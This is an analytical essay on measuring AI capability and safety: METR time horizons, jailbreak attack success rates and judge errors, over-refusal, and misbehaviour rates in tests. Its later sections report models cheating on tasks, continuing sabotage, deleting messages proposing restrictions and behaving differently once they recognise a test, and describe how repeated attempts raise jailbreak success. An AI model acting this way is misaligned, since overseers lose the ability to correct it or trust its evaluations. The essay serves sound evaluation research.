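Vague instructions and awkward settings slow people down too, so human time already reflects part of their effect. They distort the time horizon only if they hinder models and people to different degrees. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks. Human time can still strongly predict success, as METR's summary of the research reports, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Length can be a good predictor across that range even if messiness makes a large difference among tasks of similar length.

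OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison of how success rates vary with task length and with kind of work. In October 2026, the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and on 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours. In a breakdown by kind of work, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models).

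Inference tasks may also take longer than monitoring tasks, which could explain part of the 54-point gap between them. But success fell so slowly between the two length bands that length could explain the whole gap only if the inference tasks took about 40 times as long. Some other property of the work therefore probably matters as well.

### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across several domains. PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*, a summary written by a language model, reports horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software and reasoning tasks. Horizons were much shorter for visual computer use, where a model operates a computer using what appears on the screen. Doubling times ranged from about four to seven months.

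The difference between these rates, which PulseAugur describes as similar, matters over longer periods. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. Two domains that started with equal horizons would then differ by about a factor of six.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a separate time horizon for cybersecurity. It has also compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber tasks, and it says the results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. This caution is justified because developers can put different amounts of effort into cyber skills, so the gap between open and closed models could be larger or smaller in other fields.

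### Two suites with the same human times

An example shows how much the mix of tasks can change a model's horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours on tasks where it can check its own result and 30 minutes on tasks where it can't. For each kind of task, its chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the human time. This is METR's logistic curve with the slope set so that the odds of success halve whenever t doubles.

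Suites A and B contain tasks of the same lengths, but at every length, 80% of the tasks in A are checkable, compared with 20% in B.

| Human time | Checkable tasks | Other tasks | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 50% | 85% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 20% | 68% | 32% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 6% | 41% | 15% |

The model's success rate falls to 50% on tasks that take humans about 5 hours 16 minutes in suite A and 46 minutes in suite B. Its horizon therefore differs by a factor of about seven between the suites, although their human times are identical. Both figures are correct, but each is an average over a particular mix of tasks.

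Within each suite, the comparison across lengths is fair because the share of checkable tasks is the same at every length. If that share fell from 80% at 30 minutes to 20% at eight hours, the change would confound the effect of length, as familiarity did in the earlier example. Success would then drop from 85% to 15%, rather than from 85% to 41% as in suite A.

METR could remove this confounding by standardisation if it labelled each task as checkable or not and had enough of both kinds at every length. It has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so it could not do this reliably for the longest tasks.

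### MirrorCode

MirrorCode is a benchmark of long coding tasks with unusually precise specifications. METR funded and developed it with the research organisation Epoch AI (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run, so it can try any input and see the correct output.

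A solution passes only if its output matches the original program's exactly on every test. Epoch AI hides about 34% of the tests on average so that the agent can't pass by writing a program that looks up the expected answers. According to The Decoder, the benchmark has 25 target programs, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56%. Every model failed on the most complex programs.

One of its successes was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and believes that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI assistance. Even two weeks is about 80 working hours, far longer than the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6.

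The two figures are not directly comparable, since a success on one program isn't the same as a 50% success rate on programs of that length. The human time is also uncertain, because the benchmark's time estimates are guesses, as its developer, Tom Adamczewski, said on Epoch AI's podcast. The range from 2 to 17 weeks covers about three doublings, or roughly a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

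METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its main suite because the specifications are precise and checkable, because companies already train models on similar tasks, or both. Epoch AI also warns that models may have seen the original programs in training. The results alone can't distinguish these explanations, since each would raise scores on MirrorCode. A version of the benchmark with the same programs but incomplete documentation and no working copy to query would test the first explanation.

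Budgets also differ. The Decoder reports that existing software benchmarks often limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600. A fixed limit that is enough for short tasks but too small for long ones would make success fall with task length even if the model had the necessary skill.

If METR added many long tasks like these to its suite, the long tasks would become easier to check on average than the short ones, and the best models' time horizons would rise. METR staff have said that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks already in the suite.

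### GPT-5.4's ratings of METR's tasks

In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to look for properties that make a task easier or harder for AI than expected for its length. They placed GPT-5.4 in each HCAST and RE-Bench task's environment and asked it to rate the task on about 25 factors, nearly all yes-or-no questions. The factors included whether an agent could check its exact score with little effort, whether the task resembled training data, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it.

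The researcher then took the actual success rates of four models (Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and subtracted the rates predicted by each model's time-horizon curve. A positive difference means the models did better than expected from the task's length. For each factor, the researcher measured its correlation with this difference, the average gap between tasks with and without the factor, and how well the factor predicted whether models would do better or worse than expected.

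The result was mostly null. The three factors the researcher chose in advance as most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was opposite to the expected direction. In the wider set, only the factor for known approaches was significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of the three measures.

Errors in GPT-5.4's ratings may have hidden real effects. The researcher spot-checked only some of the ratings, several definitions were vague, and GPT-5.4 rated how much new thinking each task required without seeing reference solutions. Suppose that half the tasks are checkable and that models succeed 20 percentage points more often on them. If GPT-5.4 mislabelled one in five tasks in each group, 20% of the tasks under each label would belong under the other, and the measured gap would shrink to 12 points.

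The suite limits the test even more because a program can score every task in it. The analysis could compare tasks where the agent had more or less access to its score, but it could not compare software tasks to work that can't be scored automatically. The factors also overlap, and a yes-or-no rating can't record small differences. The null result is therefore weak evidence that these properties don't matter between suites. It does suggest that simple labels would not be enough to standardise METR's horizons.

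### The level of the horizon and its trend

Estimates of a horizon's level and growth rate can have different errors. For example, if a change in the task mix multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, the curve of horizon against release date moves up or down on a logarithmic scale, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

Suites A and B meet this condition if the model improves equally on both kinds of task. If its horizon doubles from 8 to 16 hours on checkable tasks and from 30 minutes to one hour on the others, its combined horizon doubles in both suites. If only its horizon on checkable tasks doubles, its combined horizon rises by 92% in A (to about 10 hours) but by only 4% in B (to about 48 minutes).

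Reinforcement learning is a good reason to expect such uneven progress. According to Newsroom America, it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models trained heavily with it would improve more on a suite like A than on one like B.

METR's estimate of the trend has also changed. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to the suite and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) put the growth rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Both the new tasks and newer models could have contributed to the faster estimate, so the change doesn't prove that the old task mix was misleading.

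Errors in the human times also affect the level of the time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in those times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long a task takes.

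ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might change the trend. Suppose a model's horizon should rise from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, but the people who attempted the long tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the short ones. METR would record the 16-hour tasks as 8-hour tasks and find three doublings instead of four. The doubling time would then appear to be 5.3 months rather than 4.

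### Equal steps in human time

Doubling times measure the pace of progress only if one doubling is comparable with another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI has this property. A thermometer's degrees are equal steps in temperature, but an extra point on a benchmark may represent a large improvement in one part of the scale and a small one in another. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or has stalled depend on the steps being equal.

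Others have defended the time horizon as an exception among benchmark metrics because it estimates a real quantity in natural units. An hour of human work does mean the same thing in any benchmark that measures it properly, unlike one more correct answer. But adding an hour of human work to a task doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model by the same amount each time.

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item response theory with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both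 are tenfold increases.

According to Lee, METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. Most of that tenfold rise falls in the flat region, so it probably reflects a smaller gain in ability than later tenfold rises. By this measure, recent progress may be more impressive than a straight line on METR's chart suggests. The flat region could come from a change in the kinds of task at those lengths, in which case a different suite might not have one.

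Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. These plots can show where human time stops tracking difficulty for AI, but they can't establish equal units of difficulty beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

### Time horizons on work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's figures with real work. Using data from the companies, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and tool errors. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long.

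Those estimates were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's general ability, rather than measured directly. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The units may also differ. Naam notes that METR times people with general skills, while an expert in the relevant field might work up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

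Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's success rates somewhat support this at the 80% level. The last two rows of the table come from a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month. Each band is placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
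| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon rises by less than a third in seven months. The 80% horizon is a rough extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and it matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because Naam used an adjusted figure. Still, two people using different success rates could reach opposite conclusions about the same progress.

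The mix of tasks may have changed as well. OpenAI's researchers choose what work to give their agents, and they may assign harder tasks as the agents improve. The success rate on tasks of a given length would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

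## Attack success rates on sets of harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with violence, weapons and other harms. To test these safeguards, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, either as written or in versions altered to get past the safeguards (jailbreaks). The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the safeguards fail, as scored by a judge, which can be a person, a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, or another language model. These tests cover harm that a user asks for, not misbehaviour that a model shows unprompted.

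Harmful requests have no obvious measure of size, and the published attack success rate is usually an average over the whole set. Readers therefore can't tell from a rate of 10% alone whether the set consists mostly of copyright requests or weapons requests, or whether the requests are detailed or vague. They also can't tell whether the testers tried each request once or a hundred times, or whether the judge mistook safe responses for harmful ones.

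### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines when two attack success rates can support the claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is more effective. It treats each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester must state what counts as a harmful response, which distribution the requests come from, and what resources and information the attacker has.

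They give two conditions that are together sufficient. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two underlying probabilities is meaningful. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its underlying probability.

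One of their examples fails the first condition. An earlier study of Llama 2 13B reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for a rival. The new method got 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the rival got only one. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The 58-point gap is not evidence that the new method is better.

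Another example, a study of 17 jailbreaks, fails the second condition because many of its 160 "harmful" requests are harmless. The requests were based on AI companies' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One request asked about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The jailbreak study had nevertheless presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

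### Repeated attempts

Allowing more attempts raises the attack success rate, but the size of the increase depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, the expected share of n requests that succeed at least once in K attempts is

$$\text{ASR}(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^K\bigr]$$

Suppose every request in set A succeeds with probability 1%. In set B, 1% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. In set C, a tenth of the requests succeed with probability 10% and the rest never do.

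| Attempts per request | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

A tester who tried each request once could not tell these sets apart. The ranking can also reverse with more attempts. A model that always failed on 2% of requests and never on the others would have twice A's attack success rate at one attempt per request but a far lower rate at 100.

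Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed such a reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate at 15. They modelled the spread of pᵢ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large K, the share of requests that fail on all K attempts is then roughly proportional to K^(−α), where α is small if many requests have almost no chance of success. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values describe the chosen set of requests and may change with another set.

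*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that, for repeated attempts at any kind of problem, success rates follow this kind of power law only if the number of problems with success probabilities near zero also follows a power law. A single attempt at each problem measures these near-zero probabilities worst, because nearly all of the attempts fail.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a real counterpart to sets A and B when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's sampling. The attack success rate with one attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate over 49 attempts rose as the responses became more varied. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others had become less likely to succeed.

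They also sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The original study had reported 31% for one attempt without a jailbreak and 88% for the best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could come from the extra attempts. The 83% is also a poor measure of danger, because many of these requests are harmless.

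*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. The first attack's success rate was 32 points higher than the second's when the first could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one, but 50 points lower when both could generate up to five. The experiment also changed how the first attack searched for a successful wording, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

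### Harm categories and sources of requests

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 harm categories. Each model received every request unchanged and then in versions altered by known jailbreaks. For six of the categories, the table shows the share of responses the judge rated unsafe.

| Category | Unchanged requests | Jailbreaks |
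|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| All 11 categories | 11.1% | 18.7% |

The mix of categories greatly affects the attack success rate on unchanged requests. For the same eight models, the rate would be 2.6% on a set split evenly between violent crimes and weapons, but 19.0% on one split evenly between hate and sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rates would be 17.3% and 19.7%, so the mix matters much less.

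These differences don't show that the models guard against violence better than against sexual content. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this inference to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They consider a comparison between categories reasonable if each set matches the harmful requests real users send.

Maple and colleagues instead kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models, then favoured the ones that most of the 12 had handled safely. Every request had therefore drawn unsafe responses from at least 17% of the screening models, yet the eight models in the final test gave unsafe responses to only 1.6% of the requests about violent crimes. The final models may be safer than the screening models, but some of the unsafe verdicts in the screening could also have been chance results or judge errors, the same problem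 that affected the images chosen by a noisy vote.

The measured effect of jailbreaks also depends on which models are tested. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and by 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution that this difference is not direct evidence of safer models, because the requests, attacks, judge and models all changed. Among the three smaller models in version 1.0, the increase was still about 21 points.

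Results also vary between sets from different sources. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined published results for several sets of harmful requests and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect safety score. The pass rate was 67% on HarmBench, a widely used set, and 92% to 94% on some other sets. A quarter of HarmBench's items (100 of 398) ask for copyrighted text, and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that refused every dangerous request but reproduced copyrighted text on request could therefore fail a quarter of the test.

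The requests may also be worded differently from real attacks. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that openly alarming words, which real attackers would rarely use, are unusually common in HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used set. A safeguard that reacted mainly to such words would do better on these sets than against real attacks.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss harmful responses or flag safe ones. If a is the true success rate at one attempt, the expected measured rate is

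$$\text{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR is the share of safe responses that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true rates are both 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the harmful and 16% of the safe responses from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

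The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of real models. In a 2024 study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger disagreement. One attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% according to a language model that rated how specific and convincing the responses were. The attack ranked first of eight by one judge and last by the other. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request, so those responses contained no refusal phrase but gave no help.

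Maple and colleagues tested their judge on responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, even a model that never gave an unsafe response would score about 38%, but the benchmark's overall rate with jailbreaks was only 18.7%. The judge must therefore flag a far smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark includes more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. This makes the published error rates unsuitable for correcting the benchmark's results.

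Other studies have changed one thing at a time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as restyling a response could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 points. In *SoK* (2025), a judge's verdicts on the same saved responses differed by 71 to 87 points depending on whether it was given the original request or the altered version. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges also become less reliable when the attack, the model or the harm category changes.

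Checking more responses per request makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would score 63% with 100 responses per request, the same as set A. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B. Both judges gave a rate of 0% with one response per request, but with 100, the phrase-matching program gave 100% and the language-model judge gave 50%. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so even 50% may overstate how often Llama gave real help.

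### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. They usually choose harmless requests that look harmful, such as "how to kill a Python process", an example from *aiXamine* (2025). That test combines several sets with different lists of risks, so its score also depends on the mix of sets.

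Some responses to harmful requests are neither harmful answers nor explicit refusals, so the refusal rate is not 100% minus the attack success rate. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna gave a harmful answer to 2.7% of harmful requests and explicitly refused 46.0%, which leaves about half in neither category.

Suppose a model refuses 24% of harmless requests that look harmful and 1% of other harmless requests. It would score 24% on a typical over-refusal test. But if only 1% of a user's harmless requests looked harmful, the model would refuse about 1.2% of all that user's harmless requests. The test score helps developers find where the model is too cautious, but it doesn't measure how often that user would be refused.

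Real results show a similar contrast. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 left 23.6% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult over-refusal set, unanswered, with a separate filter blocking 17.4% and the model refusing 6.2%. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused only 2.3% to 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so some refusals may have been correct.

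These figures come from different models, but the Beam report also compares one model's behavior on both kinds of request. Beam was less likely to answer harmless requests related to harmful topics, but it had the lowest refusal rate of the three models on WildChat.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how testers detect refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that matching refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from a judge, because the model often begins with such a phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the figures were 7.0% and 11.5%. Phrase matching widened the gap between the two models from 9 points to 26.

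### Safety scores and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability across dozens of models. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

General capability, unlike the mix of harm categories, is a property of the models rather than the requests, so standardising the requests would not remove this confounder. Differences in capability can produce a real gap between two models' scores, which a reader may wrongly attribute to better safeguards. Comparing versions of the same model with and without a particular safeguard would test its effect more directly.

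Capability can also make a model look less safe. A weaker model may recognise fewer harmful requests but be unable to give useful answers to those it accepts. *LJ-Bench* (2026) checked whether inability explained the low harm scores of a small model, Gemma-2B. The model could give detailed answers when its safeguards failed, but it refused 62.9% to 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack, so its low scores came mainly from refusals.

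Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to unchanged requests. The cause is less clear here. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misclassified their responses.

Later studies found that the link with capability varies between tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks. On several of them, more capable models were reportedly more vulnerable to attack, though the review did not verify those results. For *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Models' average accuracy across the two kinds of record had a rank correlation of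 0.71 with their scores on the knowledge test MMLU, but the share of safe records they labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16.

R-Judge's main score also rewards a default answer, as accuracy on satisfiability problems did. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but correctly labelled the smallest share of R-Judge's harmless records, only 4%. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so this small model may have scored well partly because it couldn't complete the tasks.

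Small samples of models can produce misleading correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and the share of harmless records labelled correctly (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was close to zero (+0.02).

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability generally ranked models consistently, while tests of refusal often had correlations near or below zero. The paper does not take this as proof that the tests are poorly designed, because safety may have several separate parts. Safety tests that measure closely related things agree better. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from Ren and colleagues and found that three jailbreak tests clearly agreed with each other, while most of the other safety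 tests it examined showed little agreement. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and another jailbreak test after adjusting for capability.

### When an attacker chooses the requests

For ordinary use, the mix of requests can confound a comparison, just as the mix of items can in any other benchmark. A tester who knows how often users send each kind of request can standardise the results to those frequencies.

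This analogy fails when there is an attacker, because the mix of requests then depends on the model. An attacker looks for requests that get past a particular model and stops using the ones that fail, whereas a generator of random formulas doesn't search for those that slow down a particular solver. Weights based on ordinary traffic would therefore understate the risk from an attacker.

Set B looked much safer than set A at 100 attempts per request, because repeating a failed request in B never helps. But an attacker who would accept help with any request could instead try 100 different ones, and the chance of at least one success would be about 63% in both sets. A successful request from B would then work every time the attacker reused or shared it, while one from A would work only once in 100 attempts on average.

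Worst-case analysis doesn't require assuming a mix of requests, but it can't distinguish these sets either, because an attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed on both. Measuring how much effort success takes would be more informative. The definition of the attack success rate should therefore specify the attacker's resources and whether one harmful goal can replace another.

An average over attacks can also understate what an attacker could achieve. The 18.7% that Maple and colleagues report is an average over eleven known attacks, but an attacker could use whichever works best on the target. For one of the eight models in the final results, the success rate may instead be too high, because Maple and colleagues had chosen the settings for their attacks by testing them on that model and two others.

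Developers can also tune models to known attacks, so Maple and colleagues keep theirs secret. A model trained to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak could score well on the test but refuse harmless requests written in the same style and fail against a new attack.

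## Rates of misbehaviour in tests and in use

An attack success rate covers harm that a user asks for, while other safety tests look for harm that nobody requested, such as lying about completed work, exceeding permissions or cheating on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests.

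A misbehaviour rate is a weighted average over scenarios, just as a benchmark score is a weighted average over items. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tasks it can't solve honestly and never on the others. It will cheat on 12% of the tasks in a test if it can't solve 60% of them honestly, but on only 1% if it can't solve 5% of them. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that, according to AISI, near-impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions, so a test full of very hard tasks gives models more reason to cheat than most ordinary work does. Scenarios also differ in how obviously they are tests and in how much opportunity they give for misbehaviour, since an agent without internet access can't attack outside systems.

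### Motive, instructions and opportunity

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how much such properties matter. They built 11 environments in which they could switch 12 factors on or off independently. In one scenario, an agent can delete messages that propose restricting it. They ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models and set the factors at random, so that no factor was systematically paired with another. This is close to the factorial design Hooker recommended for satisfiability solvers.

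Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning they changed what a goal-seeking agent would gain by misbehaving. The two most influential were giving the model an explicit goal and implying that the humans wanted something else. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for each. If a model misbehaved in 4% of scenarios with neither factor, and the two odds ratios multiplied, it would misbehave in about 8.6% of scenarios with both.

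The other six factors, such as the date of the scenario or an explicit instruction not to do anything humans would disapprove of, explained about as much of the change in behaviour. AISI calls this even split somewhat arbitrary because it depends on which factors the team chose. The random design gives good evidence that the factors affect behaviour, but it can't show how often those factors occur in real work. AISI acknowledges that researchers find concerning behaviour by searching for it, so its prevalence "in the wild" is unclear.

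Some tests create the opportunity for misbehaviour. In one set, AISI gave models research tasks in which sabotage had already begun, and recorded how often they continued it. AISI reports rates of 7% for Claude Mythos Preview, 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. To turn the 7% into a rate of sabotage in use, a developer would also need to know how often Mythos Preview encounters tasks in which sabotage has already begun.

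### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluation company Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo doubted how much it could learn from the results.

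Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test scenarios as tests, its measured rate is about 1.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real work for a test, its rate in use is about 9.6%. Standardisation could correct the difference in principle, but in 1,000 test runs the model would take only about 10 to be real and misbehave in about one of those. The bias can also go the other way, since a model might attack a system more readily if it believes the system is simulated.

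### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by testing new models on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the misbehaviour rate after release. The team could check this forecast by running the same grader on the released model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

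The team also measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each full record and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

| Source of the record | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
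|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer or user, and reward hacking means getting a high score in an unintended way. The gap between the first two columns makes it hard to say how often GPT-5.2 actually recognised a test. The first column shows that it could tell when asked, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions, while the second counts only cases where it wrote the thought down. Evaluators who drop the runs in which a model mentions a test therefore can't assume that it took the rest to be real. On all three measures, however, the replayed conversations were much closer to real use than these tests were.

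Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it had selected because earlier models failed on them, got the direction right in seven. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their main forecasts before looking at the real rates. These forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories and were no better on average, though many of the rates had barely changed.

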